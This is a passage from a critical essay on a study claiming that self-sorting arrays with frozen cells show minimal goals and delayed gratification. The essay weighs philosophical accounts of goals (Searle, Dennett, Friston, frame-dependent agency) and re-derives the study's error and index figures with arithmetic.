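*Beyond efficiency* (2013), by the University of New Mexico computer scientist David Ackley, is more closely related to the damage experiments. Ackley was worried about computers that crash. He argued that programmers value only correctness and efficiency, and that making programs efficient removes the redundancy that would have protected them from faults.

Ackley illustrated this by sorting a shuffled deck of 52 cards with quicksort, merge sort and bubble sort. Quicksort and merge sort are much faster than bubble sort on long lists, because they make fewer comparisons and often move items a long way. All three algorithms used the same component to compare cards, and it gave a random answer on 10% of comparisons. Ackley scored each result by adding up how far each card ended from its correct position. A perfectly sorted deck scores 0, a reversed deck scores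 1,352, and a randomly ordered deck scores 901 on average.

Bubble sort made the smallest errors on average across 1,000 decks, but Ackley showed the averages only as bars on a chart. *tensort* is a family of sorting algorithms, some of them designed for Ackley's conditions. It comes with its own figures for a shuffled deck: 202 positional errors for quicksort, 201 for merge sort and 4 for bubble sort.

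Ackley reported numbers for a harsher test, in which the faulty component also repeated its previous answer half the time. Bubble sort's error rose to nearly 90, while quicksort's passed 550 and merge sort's passed 650, more than two thirds of the error of a randomly ordered deck.

His explanation is that bubble sort compares the same cards again and again, so a later comparison can repair an earlier mistake, and that it moves cards only one place at a time, which limits the harm from any mistake that remains. He found that quicksort and merge sort became competitive in the milder test if they made each comparison six times and took the most common answer. A rough count supports his view that redundancy explains the difference. Merge sort needs at most 249 comparisons for 52 cards, or about 1,500 with sixfold repetition, while a simple bubble sort makes up to 1,326. With the sticky component,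 however, both six-vote versions still had errors above 250.

Before Ackley, *Robustness versus Performance in Sorting and Tournament Algorithms* (2009) had already examined six standard algorithms with faulty comparisons, including the three that Zhang and colleagues used. The less efficient algorithms were generally more robust, although how an algorithm sorts also mattered.

Ackley remarked that nobody had designed bubble sort to be robust, and he asked how other algorithms would behave. Zhang and colleagues asked nearly the same question eleven years later, and they thank him for his comments on their manuscript. He corrupted the comparisons, whereas they disabled movement. He also scored only the final order, so he couldn't have seen whether a sort temporarily makes the array less ordered. Their claim to be first holds on that narrow point, but the broader idea that a familiar sort can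 withstand damage nobody planned for had already been published.

### Does it matter that the results are old?

A defender of the study can accept all of this history, because the age of a result has no bearing on whether the behaviour is intelligent. If a self-sorting array has a minimal competence, then odd–even sort already had it in 1972, and the only mistake was not calling it a competence.

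That reply succeeds, but it also shows that both sides confuse "surprising" with "intelligent". If clustering was to be expected, as vladiim argues, the study is less novel, but its definition of intelligence is unaffected. Zhang and colleagues also rely on surprise, putting "unexpected competencies" in their title and returning to the unexpected throughout. Dijkstra's months of doubt show that a short, fully transparent set of rules can astonish the expert who wrote it, and hardly anyone would take his astonishment as a measure of the ring's intelligence.

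The precedents are a stronger objection when judged by Levin's own standard of efficient prediction and control, because the older vocabulary meets that standard very well. Someone who knows that an array follows the odd–even procedure can predict that 100 numbers will be in order within 100 steps, while someone who knows only that the array has a goal can predict only that it will get there eventually. Dijkstra showed that his ring can fail to settle if K is too small, which nobody could derive from the statement that the ring "seeks" a single privilege. Ackley came to damage a sort and observe the result by thinking about crashed computers, so researchers didn't need to think of sorting as behaviour to try this.

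Levin could answer that a word like "competence" is meant to cover rings, arrays and tadpoles, and that we can always predict less with a general term than with a specialised one. That may be a good reason to have such a word in biology, where nobody has the equivalent of Dijkstra's proof, but such proofs do exist for sorting algorithms.

### Whose goal is it?

The last argument is that the programmer chose the goal. An array ends in increasing order because the programmer wrote the comparison to put smaller values first. Zhang and colleagues themselves refer to "algorithmically specified goals".

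The strongest form of the argument also explains the robustness. Under the bubble rule, a cell can move as long as any two neighbours are in the wrong order. If no two neighbours are, the array is sorted. An undamaged array can therefore stop only in sorted order, and it has to stop because every swap removes one of its inversions. If somebody scrambles the array halfway through, the cells continue exactly as they would in a run that started from the new order. They don't detect the disturbance or respond to it in any special way.

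Unreliable swaps make little difference for the same reason. In one demonstration in *Context Completes the Rule*, each required swap has a 15% chance of failing. But the program checks the same pair again two steps later, and it runs for 200 steps on a list of 20 numbers that would need at most 20 steps if no swaps failed. A single movable frozen cell makes no difference either, because its neighbours can make every swap it needs. Zhang and colleagues found an average final error of 0 for the cell-view bubble sort in this case.

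The usual reply is that organisms also follow rules they didn't choose. A frog doesn't choose the shape of its face, and people don't choose to need food. If a goal has to originate with the system that pursues it, few animals have goals.

This reply works against the claim that the goal belongs to the programmer. A clearer example than the frog is a programmer who wants increasing order but accidentally writes the comparison the wrong way round. The array will settle in decreasing order from any start, even when some swaps fail. If the array has a minimal goal, that goal depends on the rule the cells are running and not on what the programmer wanted. The programmer's role doesn't settle whether any goal exists apart from somebody's description of the system.

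The reply is much weaker against the explanation of robustness. Explaining a competence doesn't abolish it, but with people, the higher-level description makes further predictions possible. Anyone who knows that a colleague intends to catch the 8:15 train can predict things that no one could work out from her neurons. For the undamaged bubble sort, the rule-based explanation takes a few sentences and gives the outcome from every starting order, so adding that the array has a goal yields no further prediction.

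Clustering is the only result this argument doesn't apply to, because no one wrote it into the code. Zhang and colleagues distinguish a mechanism's "explicit goals" from its emergent behaviours for this reason. If the arrays have any goal that a programmer didn't give them, it would have to be clustering.

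## The case that the goals lie in the observer's description

Some critics deny that the array has any goal, whether its own or the programmer's. In their view, a run consists only of values, comparisons and swaps, and the observer supplies words like "goal", "barrier" and "delay".

### What the observer adds

It is a fact about a run that a certain cell stayed put. The cell is a *barrier* only if the array is heading somewhere, and Zhang and colleagues chose sorted order as the destination. "Delay" also depends on their choice of sortedness as the measure of progress. If they had counted inversions instead, every swap under the bubble rule would have been progress.

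The researchers' choice of measure is easiest to see in an experiment where they mixed cells that sort in increasing order with cells that sort in decreasing order. When bubble cells sorted upwards and insertion cells downwards, the arrays ended at a sortedness of 73.73%, the share of neighbouring pairs that increase. If no value repeats, the remaining pairs all decrease, so scoring the same arrays for decreasing order would give about 27%, and nothing in the arrays makes either score the right one.

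The study's wording sometimes attributes more to a cell than its rule contains. One caption says that a cell with the value 3 "wants to swap to 3rd position but it can't", and so takes fourth position as the best alternative. The selection rule contains a target position, a comparison and a shift of one place to the right, but no ranking of alternatives.

A property can depend on an observer's choice and still be real. A train passenger, for example, is at rest relative to the seat but moving fast relative to the track. The dispute is over whether goals are like speed in this respect.

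### Searle's as-if aims

In *The Rediscovery of the Mind* (1992), the philosopher John Searle distinguishes real goals from apparent ones by their *intentionality*, the way a mental state such as a desire is about something. A thirsty person really does want to drink, and Searle calls the intentionality of that desire intrinsic. People also call a dry lawn thirsty, but the lawn only behaves *as if* it wanted water. A French sentence about thirst does mean something, but only because French speakers use it that way, so its intentionality is derived from theirs.

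On this account, a cell "wants" to swap only in the sense that a dry lawn is "thirsty." The array also has some derived meaning, because the researchers decided that a stored value would stand for a nose or an eye.

Searle has no objection to as-if talk, as long as nobody takes it literally. He could therefore accept a minimal goal in the study's sense, which involves no knowing or wanting. But he couldn't accept Levin's continuum, on which the array has a very small amount of what people have a lot of. Searle insists that as-if intentionality isn't a kind of intentionality. He allows for doubtful cases, such as fleas and grasshoppers, but doesn't think they blur the distinction.

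He also has a different idea of what counts as evidence. He is sure that his dog is conscious, partly because of its behaviour and partly because its eyes, ears and skin plainly play the same causal role as his own. By that standard, the frozen-cell experiments couldn't be evidence of a real goal whatever they had found, because they yield only behaviour, and anyone can read the cause of that behaviour in a few lines of code.

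He argues for keeping the distinction because without it everything would have a mind. A dropped stone follows a law of motion, so it behaves as if it wanted to reach the centre of the earth. This is a problem for anyone who finds goals throughout physics. But we can also exclude stones by asking whether mentioning a goal helps anyone predict what they do.

Searle was just as sceptical about computation itself. In his presidential address to the American Philosophical Association, Searle, in *Is the Brain a Digital Computer?*, argued that a physical state counts as a 0 or a 1 only because somebody assigns it that role. By the textbook definition, he said, the wall behind him was running the word processor Wordstar, because some pattern of its molecules' movements has the same structure as the program. He granted that a stricter definition, requiring the right causal relations between states,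 could probably exclude the wall. In his view it would still leave the assigning to an observer. (*Searle, Syntax, and Observer Relativity* (1996) is a critical reply to his arguments for this claim.)

Suppose a chip stores each number as a pattern of voltages, and that under the usual code a sorting run goes from 3 4 1 2 to 1 2 3 4. If the same voltages are read under a code that swaps 1 with 4 and 2 with 3, the run goes from 2 1 4 3 to 4 3 2 1. The same physical process sorts the numbers into increasing order under one code and decreasing order under the other.

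But under either code, all 24 arrangements of the four patterns lead to the same final arrangement. The code only determines what an observer calls that arrangement. By contrast, someone can match the wall's molecules to one run of a program, but has no reason to think the molecules would have matched a different run if the input had been different.

Searle's argument also poses a problem for critics who say that the arrays are *merely* computing. If he is right, "it compares two numbers" is as much an interpretation as "it is trying to sort them", so these critics can't say that the computation is there without an observer and only the goals are added by one.

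### Dennett's test

Daniel Dennett argued that we should describe a system as having goals when doing so is useful. In his *intentional stance*, we treat the system as having beliefs and goals. The alternatives are the *design stance*, in which we predict its behavior from how it is built to work, and the *physical stance*, in which we predict it from the laws of physics.

In *Real Patterns*, Dennett (1991) counts a pattern as real if some description of the data is shorter than a complete list of the data, whether or not anyone has found that description. His example is a picture of 900 dots, in which rows of ten black dots and ten white dots alternate, with some random errors. Listing every dot takes 900 bits. "Ten black, ten white, and so on, except at these places" takes fewer, unless the errors are so common that listing them makes the description at least as long.

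A sort passes easily. Textbook bubble sort makes about 2,475 swaps on 100 shuffled numbers. Listing them takes about 16,400 bits, since each swap involves one of 99 neighbouring pairs. The starting order takes only 525 bits, and a few lines of code then give every swap. "It ends in increasing order" is shorter still, though it gives only the final state. Both descriptions beat the list, so both patterns are real. (The criterion is generous. McAllister (2026), in *Is Any Pattern Nonreal?*, takes up the question of whether it leaves anything out.)

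The harder question is whether attributing a goal to an algorithm adds anything once someone knows its rule. Dennett imagines a vast pattern in Conway's Game of Life that works as a computer and plays chess. Predicting its next move from the cells would mean following trillions of them through hundreds of thousands of steps, while someone who treats it as a chess player only has to look for a good move. A sorting algorithm's rule is about as short as a description of its goal, so the goal may add little.

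He also describes two people who bet on the same data using different patterns and can both get rich, even if one pattern is cruder. Suppose one person bets based on the array's goal, expecting it to get as near to sorted order as the damage permits. If the frozen cell is movable, the array could reach full order, so this person bets on no errors. An immovable cell is in the wrong place 99 times in 100, which forces at least one error, so the lowest possible average is 0.99 errors. Zhang and colleagues report the actual averages over 100 runs.

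| Cell-view version, with one frozen cell | Lowest possible average error | Average error in the study |
|---|---|---|
| Bubble, movable | 0 | 0 |
| Selection, movable | 0 | 2.24 |
| Bubble, immovable | 0.99 | 1.91 |
| Selection, immovable | 0.99 | 1.0 |

Predicting that the array will reach the goal is far more accurate than chance, since a shuffled array of 100 has 49.5 errors on average. The prediction is almost exactly right in two of the four cases and clearly wrong in the other two, but an observer can't tell from the stated goal which cases will be wrong.

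Someone who predicts the result from the bubble rule can do better. No number can pass an immovable frozen cell, so the parts of the array on either side sort separately. If the 3 in 5 2 3 1 4 is frozen, the array stops at 2 5 3 1 4, even though the 3 is already in its proper place and the other numbers could line up around it. Errors can occur only next to the frozen cell. Averaging over every position and value that cell might have gives 1.90 errors, and the study found 1.91. The same reasoning gives 3.67 errors for two frozen cells and 5.35 for three, and the study reported averages of 3.72 and 5.37.

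The person predicting from the goal could also get these cases right by adding that the cells can only swap with neighbours, but that addition includes most of the rule.

The case for goal talk is stronger with mixed arrays. The three algorithms have different rules but the same end state, so an observer who knows only that all the cells are sorting upwards will expect any mixture of them to sort, as every mixture did. Someone working from the rules would first have to check how they interact. Jonathan Bennett, in *Comments on Dennett from a Cautious Ally*, proposed that goal talk is legitimate only when it unifies episodes that otherwise have nothing in common, a condition meant to exclude thermostats. A single bubble sort seems to fail this condition, because its rule already unifies all the swaps. Three different rules that reach the same result come closer to meeting it.

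### A teleology "in conversation"

Levin and Goldstein discussed this study with the neuroscientist Karl Friston on the Thoughtforms Life Podcast. Friston is known for the free energy principle, which describes anything that organises itself as minimising free energy, roughly a measure of how surprising its inputs are.

He suggested finding an "energy" that is lowest when the array is in order. Thinking aloud, he said it might be as simple as the sum of the squared differences between neighbours. That sum is 1 + 9 + 1 = 11 for 3 4 1 2, and 3 for 1 2 3 4. But it is also 3 for 4 3 2 1, so it doesn't distinguish increasing from decreasing order. The number of inversions is a better choice, because it is zero only when the array is in increasing order. The cells don't calculate either quantity.

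Friston added that an observer could treat each number as a thing that senses its neighbours, predicts them and moves until its prediction comes true. Levin asked what status this description has, given that the algorithm is six lines of code and contains no predictions. Friston called his answer deflationary. He said that the free energy principle only describes things that organise themselves, and that the description acquires a teleology, an account in terms of purposes, "in conversation, but only in conversation". Nobody has to speak of decisions or basal cognition, he said, but doing so can be very useful when talking to somebody else.

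Both sides can quote Friston, because he permits Levin to use the vocabulary but admits that it's optional. I'd side with the critic on what the vocabulary proves, because Friston's principle is meant to cover everything that organises itself. He compared a perfect linear sort to a crystal, and a description that also fits crystals can't be evidence that a sorting array has something they lack.

Goldstein made a narrower point that is easier to test. He noticed that when cells of the same algotype are next to each other, an observer can describe the row of algotypes more briefly. Levin wondered whether that row was part of the data, since it no longer matters once the numbers are in order. Goldstein replied that leaving it out meant "imposing as an observer an assumption that the list is finished moving". If somebody reshuffled the array, the algotypes would affect what happened next, so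 an observer who chose to leave them out would make worse predictions.

### Four choices before anyone can measure agency

Abel, Barreto and colleagues (2025) generalise the worry about observers in *Agency Is Frame-Dependent*. The researchers, most of them at Google DeepMind, define agency as a system's capacity to steer outcomes towards a goal. They argue that nobody can measure it without a *reference frame*, a set of four prior choices. Each choice affects how we judge the array's agency.

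An observer has to decide whether the agent is a single cell or the whole array. If it is a single cell, a frozen neighbour is an external obstacle, like the wall between Romeo and Juliet, but if it is the whole array, the frozen cell is an injury, like the frog's missing foot. Levin's phrase for such cells on the podcast, "broken cells or barriers", covers both descriptions.

The observer also needs a set of causal variables to decide whether the system is the source of its own actions. Abel and colleagues contrast a bird flapping its wings with a wall that a wrecking ball knocks over. If the variables are the cells' individual rules, an active cell resembles the bird, and a movable frozen cell resembles the wall. If the variables describe the processor running all the rules, a single machine moves every number, much as in the textbook versions.

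Attributing goals requires some principle for telling meaningful goals from trivial ones. Abel and colleagues point out that a rock could have the goal of convincing everyone that it's a rock. In the mathematics of inferring goals from behaviour, a reward of zero for every outcome is consistent with anything a system does. Similarly, the array that got stuck at 2 5 3 1 4 succeeded if its goal was to end there. Abel and colleagues mention Dennett's criterion of usefulness as one way to exclude such goals.

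Finally, the observer must decide which changes in behaviour count as adaptation. A bubble cell moves left, moves right or stays put depending on its neighbours, so in one sense it adapts constantly. But it always responds to the same neighbours in the same way, so in another sense it never adapts.

Under the stricter standard that Zachary Kenton and colleagues propose in *Discovering Agents*, an agent is a system that would behave differently if its actions had different effects. A rock that happens to be the ideal size for blocking a pipe is not an agent, because it wouldn't grow if the pipe were wider. If swaps started to move numbers the wrong way, the cells would keep following the same rule, so the array alone isn't an agent by this standard. But the programmer would notice and rewrite the rule, so the array together with its programmer could be one. The verdict in *Discovering Agents*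 therefore depends on whether the observer counts the process that created the system.

Abel and colleagues describe their argument as purely philosophical and leave a formal definition and proof for later. They also call the choices arbitrary, which seems to me stronger than the argument supports. They show that an observer can usually find at least two plausible frames that give different answers, but that doesn't mean all frames are equally good. Their own list of subjects for further research includes the question of which principles for choosing a frame are defensible.

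### Agent or device?

One such principle already has a mathematical form. Orseau, McGill and Legg (2018), in *Agents and Devices*, compare two ways of explaining the same behaviour. A *device* model states what the system does in response to each input. An *agent* model states a goal and assumes that the system mostly picks the best action for reaching it. If the two kinds of model start out equally likely, Bayes' rule gives:

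probability of "agent" = G ÷ (G + D)

G is the probability that the agent models, taken together, gave to the observed behaviour, and D is the same for the device models.

The researchers tested this with a triangle moving around a small grid that contained walls and four coloured balloons. When the triangle went straight to the magenta balloon, the agent models were favoured by nearly 950 to 1. It still counted as an agent when it took 66 steps to reach the blue balloon, although the shortest path was 36. When it ran in circles, or turned whenever it met a wall, the device models were strongly favoured. A simple reaction predicts the wall-following triangle's path better than a goal does, even though an observer might feel that it "wants to avoid walls".

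Orseau and colleagues didn't apply the method to sorting, but a simplified version can be done by hand. Suppose an array of four numbers sorts by the bubble rule, and an observer sees each neighbouring pair either swap or stay. There are four possible device rules: always swap, never swap, swap if the left number is larger, and swap if the right number is larger. There are 24 possible goals, one for each final order.

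After enough observations, only one rule and one goal still fit the array's behaviour. They make identical predictions, because swapping a pair that is out of order is also the best available move towards increasing order. The probability that the array is an agent therefore depends entirely on the observer's starting weights. If the observer spreads the weight evenly among the rules and evenly among the goals, the surviving rule has a weight of 1/4 and the surviving goal 1/24, which makes that probability 1/7. If the observer considers only two goals, increasing and decreasing order, the probability rises to 2/3.

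Orseau and colleagues would not find this embarrassing, since they call the result a subjective probability that reflects the observer's background knowledge. They also discuss giving simpler descriptions more weight. That would probably put the bubble sort near the thermostat, which they place on the "knife edge" because its rule and its goal are comparably simple. Their method has had little testing on anything complicated, though. *Towards Measuring Goal-Directedness in AI Systems* (2024) notes that they tried it only in small grid worlds.

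The comparison exposes a difficulty in the design of the sorting study. When a system's exact rule is known and short, a goal-based description can't predict its behaviour any better than the rule does, and can't be much shorter either. Orseau and colleagues' example of a system well suited to goal-based description is the network that chose moves for the Go program AlphaGo. Its mechanism is a huge list of apparently arbitrary numbers, while "it wants to win" takes four words. Zhang and colleagues picked tiny algorithms so that no hidden mechanism could explain the results, but this also left almost no room for a goal-based description to improve on the rule.

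### Is a machine that sorts really sorting?

Levin can accept most of this, since his own test of usefulness already depends partly on the observer. A bolder reply is that some words seem to require a mind but do not.

In *Algorithmic Intent*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, Zack M. Davis (2020) imagines someone who has never seen a computer and refuses to believe that computers can sort. This sceptic says that a person tidying a bookshelf intends to put the books in order, whereas the machine only follows instructions and is a "zombie sorter". Davis finds this silly because sorting means taking in a list and returning the same items in order, and theorems about sorting apply to anything that does so, including a person, a punchcard machine and a modern computer.

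That seems right, but it doesn't carry over to goals. The machine really sorts because sorting is defined without reference to intent. Davis draws the line in the same place, saying that ordinary sorting algorithms lack something the librarian has. If someone scrambles the books during her break, she notices and sorts them again, whereas an algorithm usually has no step that detects changes to a part of the list it has already dealt with.

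The cell-view versions do better here, at least for insertion sort. Suppose the textbook version has reached 1 3 4 2, with only the 2 left to insert, and someone swaps the 1 and the 3. The program moves the 2 past the 4 and stops at 3 1 2 4, because the next number is smaller. In the cell-view version, the 1 now has a larger number on its left, so it moves back to the front, and the array finishes in order. Davis's other sign of an optimising process is that its effects are easier to predict by attributing a goal to it than by simulating it in detail. For the array, predicting from the goal is about as easy as simulating the rule, so it clearly meets the first condition but barely meets the second.

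Davis would call behaviour that meets such conditions "algorithmic intent", using the adjective to warn that consciousness isn't required. Levin added a similar caveat on the podcast when he called clustering a "hidden motivation", saying "if I can use this psychological term". Viliam, a commenter on Davis's essay, objected that such redefinitions bring in the old connotations, and that by this logic a pale person "intends" to get more vitamin D from the sun. Another commenter, Said Achmiz, answered that Dennett's test excludes that case because talk of intent doesn't shorten the description. The test does exclude such cases, but Viliam's worry remains, since a reader who sees "goal" in an abstract may never reach the definition.

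### Relative or arbitrary

Davis's bookshelf also helps with the comparison between goals and speed. The order of the alphabet is a convention. He imagines another world where it runs K, U, W, O and so on, and where people would have trouble finding anything on our shelves. Whether a shelf is in order therefore depends on the alphabet. But once people have settled on one, whether a book is misplaced doesn't depend on what anyone prefers.

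Attributing a goal can work in the same way if the observer names the system, the target and the measure of success before looking at the result. An observer who says in advance that a selection array with one movable frozen cell is aiming for full order has to treat the 2.24 errors as evidence against that claim. Deciding afterwards that the array was aiming for wherever it stopped teaches the observer nothing about it, because the same could be said of any array.

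## Does the array find a way round an obstacle?

On the Thoughtforms Life Podcast, Levin told the neuropsychologist Mark Solms that when the algorithms come to a barrier, they "back off", other numbers move around for a while, "and then eventually they go around and things improve".

For this account to describe a detour, sortedness must drop, the array must get past a frozen cell, and the drop must help it do so. Zhang and colleagues published enough averages to check the first two conditions separately with some arithmetic.

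### The delayed gratification scores

A delayed gratification index of 0 means the array only regained what it had lost, and an index of 1 means it gained twice as much as it lost. Zhang and colleagues report these averages, each over 100 runs.

| Frozen cells | Cell-view bubble sort | Cell-view insertion sort |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.24 | 1.10 |
| 1 | 0.29 | 1.13 |
| 2 | 0.32 | 1.15 |
| 3 | 0.37 | 1.19 |

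Selection sort scored higher than either, but without a clear trend.

Zhang and colleagues take the upward trend in the table as evidence that the retreats aren't random, and conclude that bubble and insertion sort backtrack in a "context-sensitive manner".

Most of the index is present even when no cells are frozen, though. With none frozen, bubble sort's index is about two thirds of its value with three frozen cells, and insertion sort's is more than nine tenths.

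A higher index also doesn't necessarily mean more backtracking, because the index is a ratio. A fall of 2 points followed by a rise of 4 scores 1, while a fall of 10 followed by a rise of 15 scores only 0.5. The average can therefore increase because the drops are shallower, or because there are fewer of them on the way to the same result.

### A retreat with nothing in the way

The array 2 4 1 3 has no frozen cells. Under the bubble rule, 4 and 1 have to swap first because they are the only neighbours in the wrong order. Suppose 2 and 1 then swap before 4 and 3 do.

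| Array | Sortedness | Monotonicity error | Inversions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 4 1 3 | 75% | 1 | 3 |
| 2 1 4 3 | 50% | 2 | 2 |
| 1 2 4 3 | 75% | 1 | 1 |
| 1 2 3 4 | 100% | 0 | 0 |

Sortedness falls by 25 points and then rises by 50, so the index is 1. Yet the number of inversions (pairs in the wrong order) goes down at every step.

The array has to find a way round an obstacle, because each swap between neighbours in the wrong order removes exactly one inversion and leaves the order of every other pair unchanged. A frozen cell can prevent a swap, but it can't make a permitted swap add an inversion.

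Selection sort never increases the number of inversions either, although its swaps cover longer distances. A selection cell always moves left by swapping with a larger number, which removes one inversion. The swap also affects the numbers positioned between those two. If such a number's value lies between the two swapped values, the swap removes two more inversions. If its value lies outside that range, the number of inversions it belongs to stays the same. So none of the three cell-view algorithms ever adds an inversion, with or without damage.

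Sortedness routinely falls during bubble sort because it depends only on neighbouring pairs. When two neighbours swap, each also gets a new neighbour on the outside. Under the bubble rule, sortedness falls exactly when both outside neighbours have values between those of the two cells that swap, as when 2, 4, 1, 3 becomes 2, 1, 4, 3. In a freshly shuffled array, one in six of the possible swaps away from the ends lowers sortedness, half raise it, and a third leave it unchanged.

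Computer scientists have long known the study's monotonicity error as "Runs", which is one less than the number of ascending stretches in a list. *Amp and the partial ordering of measures of disorder, part 2*, an article on ways to measure how unsorted a list is, tabulates it for all 24 orders of four numbers. The four arrays above score 1, 2, 1 and 0. The measure is coarse, since 22 of the 24 orders score either 1 or 2. The article also explains that Heikki Mannila's 1985 definition of when a sorting algorithm takes good advantage of existing order is always relative to a chosen measure. An algorithm can do well by one measure and badly by another, so a temporary worsening on one measure is not remarkable in itself.

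The number of inversions is an especially relevant measure here because it equals the number of neighbour swaps an undamaged array still needs. By that measure, the swap that lowered the sortedness score from 75% to 50% brought 2 4 1 3 one step closer to being sorted.

### Romeo's route

A defender of the study could reasonably reply that Romeo's detour also disappears under the right measure. His straight-line distance from Juliet grows as he walks along the wall to find a gap, but his distance along the shortest open route shrinks with every step. Perhaps the number of inversions is like the distance along the route, and sortedness is like the straight-line distance. If so, an inversion count that never rises can't show that the array took no detour.

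That seems right, so the proof about inversions doesn't settle the matter alone. But Romeo's walk along the wall is a detour however distance is measured, because without the wall he would have gone straight to Juliet, and the longer way gets him to her. Levin made the corresponding claim about the array when he discussed the study with Friston and Goldstein on the Thoughtforms Life Podcast, saying that the array unsorts itself a little "in its effort to then go around the defect".

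The drop in the array 2 4 1 3 happens without a defect, so a drop doesn't show that a frozen cell has changed the array's route. The remaining question is whether numbers get past a frozen cell.

### An immovable cell in a row

Under the bubble rule, numbers can't get past an immovable one, because a number moves only by swapping with the cell beside it and a single row has no other route.

*Sorting Algorithms as a Model of Morphogenesis*, a web demonstration with no connection to Levin's team, presents its frozen-cell experiment as a test of the ability to "navigate static defects". Under its rule, an ascending cell can only swap with its left or right neighbour. This can sort the numbers on each side of an immovable defect but can't move any past it.

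Counting the errors at the edges of one such frozen cell, in place p of an array of 100, gives a prediction of 1.90 errors, close to the study's 1.91.

- The frozen cell is smaller than the cell before it unless it is the largest of the first p numbers. The chance of an error is 1 − 1/p.
- The cell after it is smaller than the frozen cell unless the frozen cell is the smallest of the last 101 − p numbers. The chance of an error is 1 − 1/(101 − p).

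Averaging over all 100 places gives:

expected errors = 2 × (1 − H ÷ 100)

Here H is 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + ... + 1/100, or about 5.19. The predictions for two and three frozen cells use the same method with three and four segments, and allow for adjacent frozen cells.

The bubble sort arrays behaved as if no number could move past an immovable cell. If some numbers had moved past one, the reported errors should have been lower than the calculated ones, and they aren't.

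About a third of the array's original disorder remains, even though an average of 1.91 errors corresponds to a sortedness of about 98%. The measure misses numbers stranded on the wrong side of the frozen cell, as long as they are in order among themselves. On average, about 32 of the other 99 numbers are stranded in this way. A shuffled array starts with about 2,475 inversions, or pairs in the wrong order, and sorting within the two segments can remove only 1,617 of them.

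### How selection sort gets past

Selection sort does get numbers past an immovable cell. If the 3 is frozen in 5 2 3 1 4, the bubble rule stops at 2 5 3 1 4. Under the selection rule, the 1 can swap directly with the 5, giving 1 2 3 5 4. The 4 and 5 then swap, which sorts the array without moving the 3.

Sortedness rose from 60% to 80% to 100%. The 1 and the 5 passed the frozen cell without any delayed gratification, because a swap at a distance doesn't involve the cells in between.

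If every other number can reach its proper side, the active cells fill the remaining places in increasing order. Each frozen cell then usually causes one error because it is in the wrong place. This gives the calculated figures for selection sort in this table.

| Immovable frozen cells | Bubble, calculated | Bubble, reported | Selection, calculated | Selection, reported |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.90 | 1.91 | 0.99 | 1.0 |
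| 2 | 3.67 | 3.72 | 1.97 | 1.96 |
| 3 | 5.35 | 5.37 | 2.94 | 2.91 |

These results count against the claim that arrays deal with obstacles by delaying gratification. The selection sort gets past immovable cells, but its delayed gratification index shows no clear trend as their number grows. The bubble sort's index rises with the number of frozen cells, but its numbers never get past an immovable cell.

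The study's illustration of a detour has a similar problem. Its caption describes a short array in which a frozen cell occupies third place, so the cell 3 takes fourth place instead. Sortedness drops, then recovers when 5 and 6 swap. The array 1 2 4 5 6 3, with the 4 frozen, fits this description.

- The 3 swaps with the 5 in fourth place, giving 1 2 4 3 6 5. Sortedness falls from 83% to 67%.
- The 5 and the 6 swap, giving 1 2 4 3 5 6. Sortedness returns to 83%.

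The 3 started to the right of the frozen cell and stopped beside it without going round. The final rise in sortedness only makes up for the earlier fall, so the delayed gratification index is 0. A bubble sort would have reached the same final order by moving the 3 left past the 6 and then the 5, and its sortedness would have stayed at 83% throughout.

The illustration also bears on the claim that nobody wrote the response into the code. The study says that under the selection rule, a cell's target shifts one place to the right when the number already there is smaller. Here the number in third place is larger, but it can't move. If the target shifted only for smaller numbers, the 3 would keep trying to swap into third place forever, so the program must also shift the target after a swap fails. A single line of code may cover both cases without referring to frozen cells. But a programmer still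 wrote the instruction to try the next place when a swap isn't possible, and that instruction produces much of the response to a blocked target.

### Why the score rises with damage

Insertion sort is puzzling in a similar way. Under the stated rule, a cell moves only when all the cells to its left are in order. A frozen cell is usually smaller than some cell on its left, and it can't move to correct this. The cells to its right should then never move, leaving about half the array shuffled and a final error of around 24.

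In Zhang and colleagues' experiments with insertion sort, the cells to the right of a frozen cell must have carried on sorting. Bubble sort had the highest error of the three algorithms when frozen cells were immovable, averaging 1.91 with one such cell, so insertion sort's average can't have been higher. The simplest explanation is that the program skips frozen cells when it checks whether the left side is in order, or restarts the check after each one. Either would be a written instruction about frozen cells, which is hard to reconcile with the statement that the algorithms contain no steps for a cell that disobeys.

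If the cells on each side of an immovable cell sort themselves separately, we can work out what should happen to the index.

Start with an undamaged array. Suppose that k numbers on the left are already in order and the next number, x, begins to move left past them. Its first swap lowers sortedness only if two conditions hold:

- at least two of the sorted numbers are larger than x;
- the number waiting to the right of x has a value between x and the largest sorted number.

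For shuffled numbers, the chance of this is 1/2 − 1/(k + 1). Later swaps of x never lower sortedness. Summing this chance over k from 2 to 98 gives an average of 44.8 drops per run, each lowering sortedness by exactly one cell.

The array begins with 49.5 errors on average and ends with none, so the rises exceed the falls by 49.5 cells in total. Dividing 49.5 by 44.8 gives an average index of 1.10. This calculation ignores any rise before the first drop, but it matches the figure Zhang and colleagues report for insertion sort with no frozen cells.

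An immovable cell cuts the array into shorter pieces. Drops are rarer near the beginning of each piece, where few numbers are in order yet, so more pieces mean fewer drops. The net gain also shrinks, because some errors remain at the end, but it shrinks more slowly than the number of drops.

| Immovable frozen cells | Expected drops per run | Expected net gain, in cells | Gain ÷ drops | Index in the study |
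|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 44.8 | 49.5 | 1.10 | 1.10 |
| 1 | 41.7 | 47.6 | 1.14 | 1.13 |
| 2 | 39.1 | 45.8 | 1.17 | 1.15 |
| 3 | 36.9 | 44.1 | 1.20 | 1.19 |

The calculated index rises almost exactly as the reported one does, even though no number passes a frozen cell in the calculation. Sortedness also drops less often as the damage increases. The index rises because each drop accounts for a larger share of the total gain.

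Zhang and colleagues give one average for each number of frozen cells, without separating movable from immovable ones. The comparison assumes the frozen cells were immovable. If they were movable, the close match would be a coincidence and the trend would need another explanation.

The same effect should push the bubble sort's index upwards. With one immovable cell, the array makes 1,617 swaps on average instead of 2,475, while its net gain in sortedness barely changes. If roughly the same share of swaps lowers sortedness, the total fall shrinks and the ratio of rise to fall increases. The size of the increase depends on the order in which the cells act, so a hand calculation can't show whether this effect explains the whole change from 0.24 to 0.37. But the index could rise even if the retreats have nothing to do with obstacles.

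### Frozen cells that others can move

A movable frozen cell is a milder fault, and bubble sort handles it well. *Self sorting cells* (swisstackle, 2023), an independent version of the rule, has separate settings for a cell that can't start a move and a cell that others can't displace. Its built-in example is the array 3 0 1 2, in which the 2 can't start a move but can be displaced. The 3 swaps with the 0, then the 1, then the 2. Sortedness stays at 75% until the last swap, which raises it to 100%.

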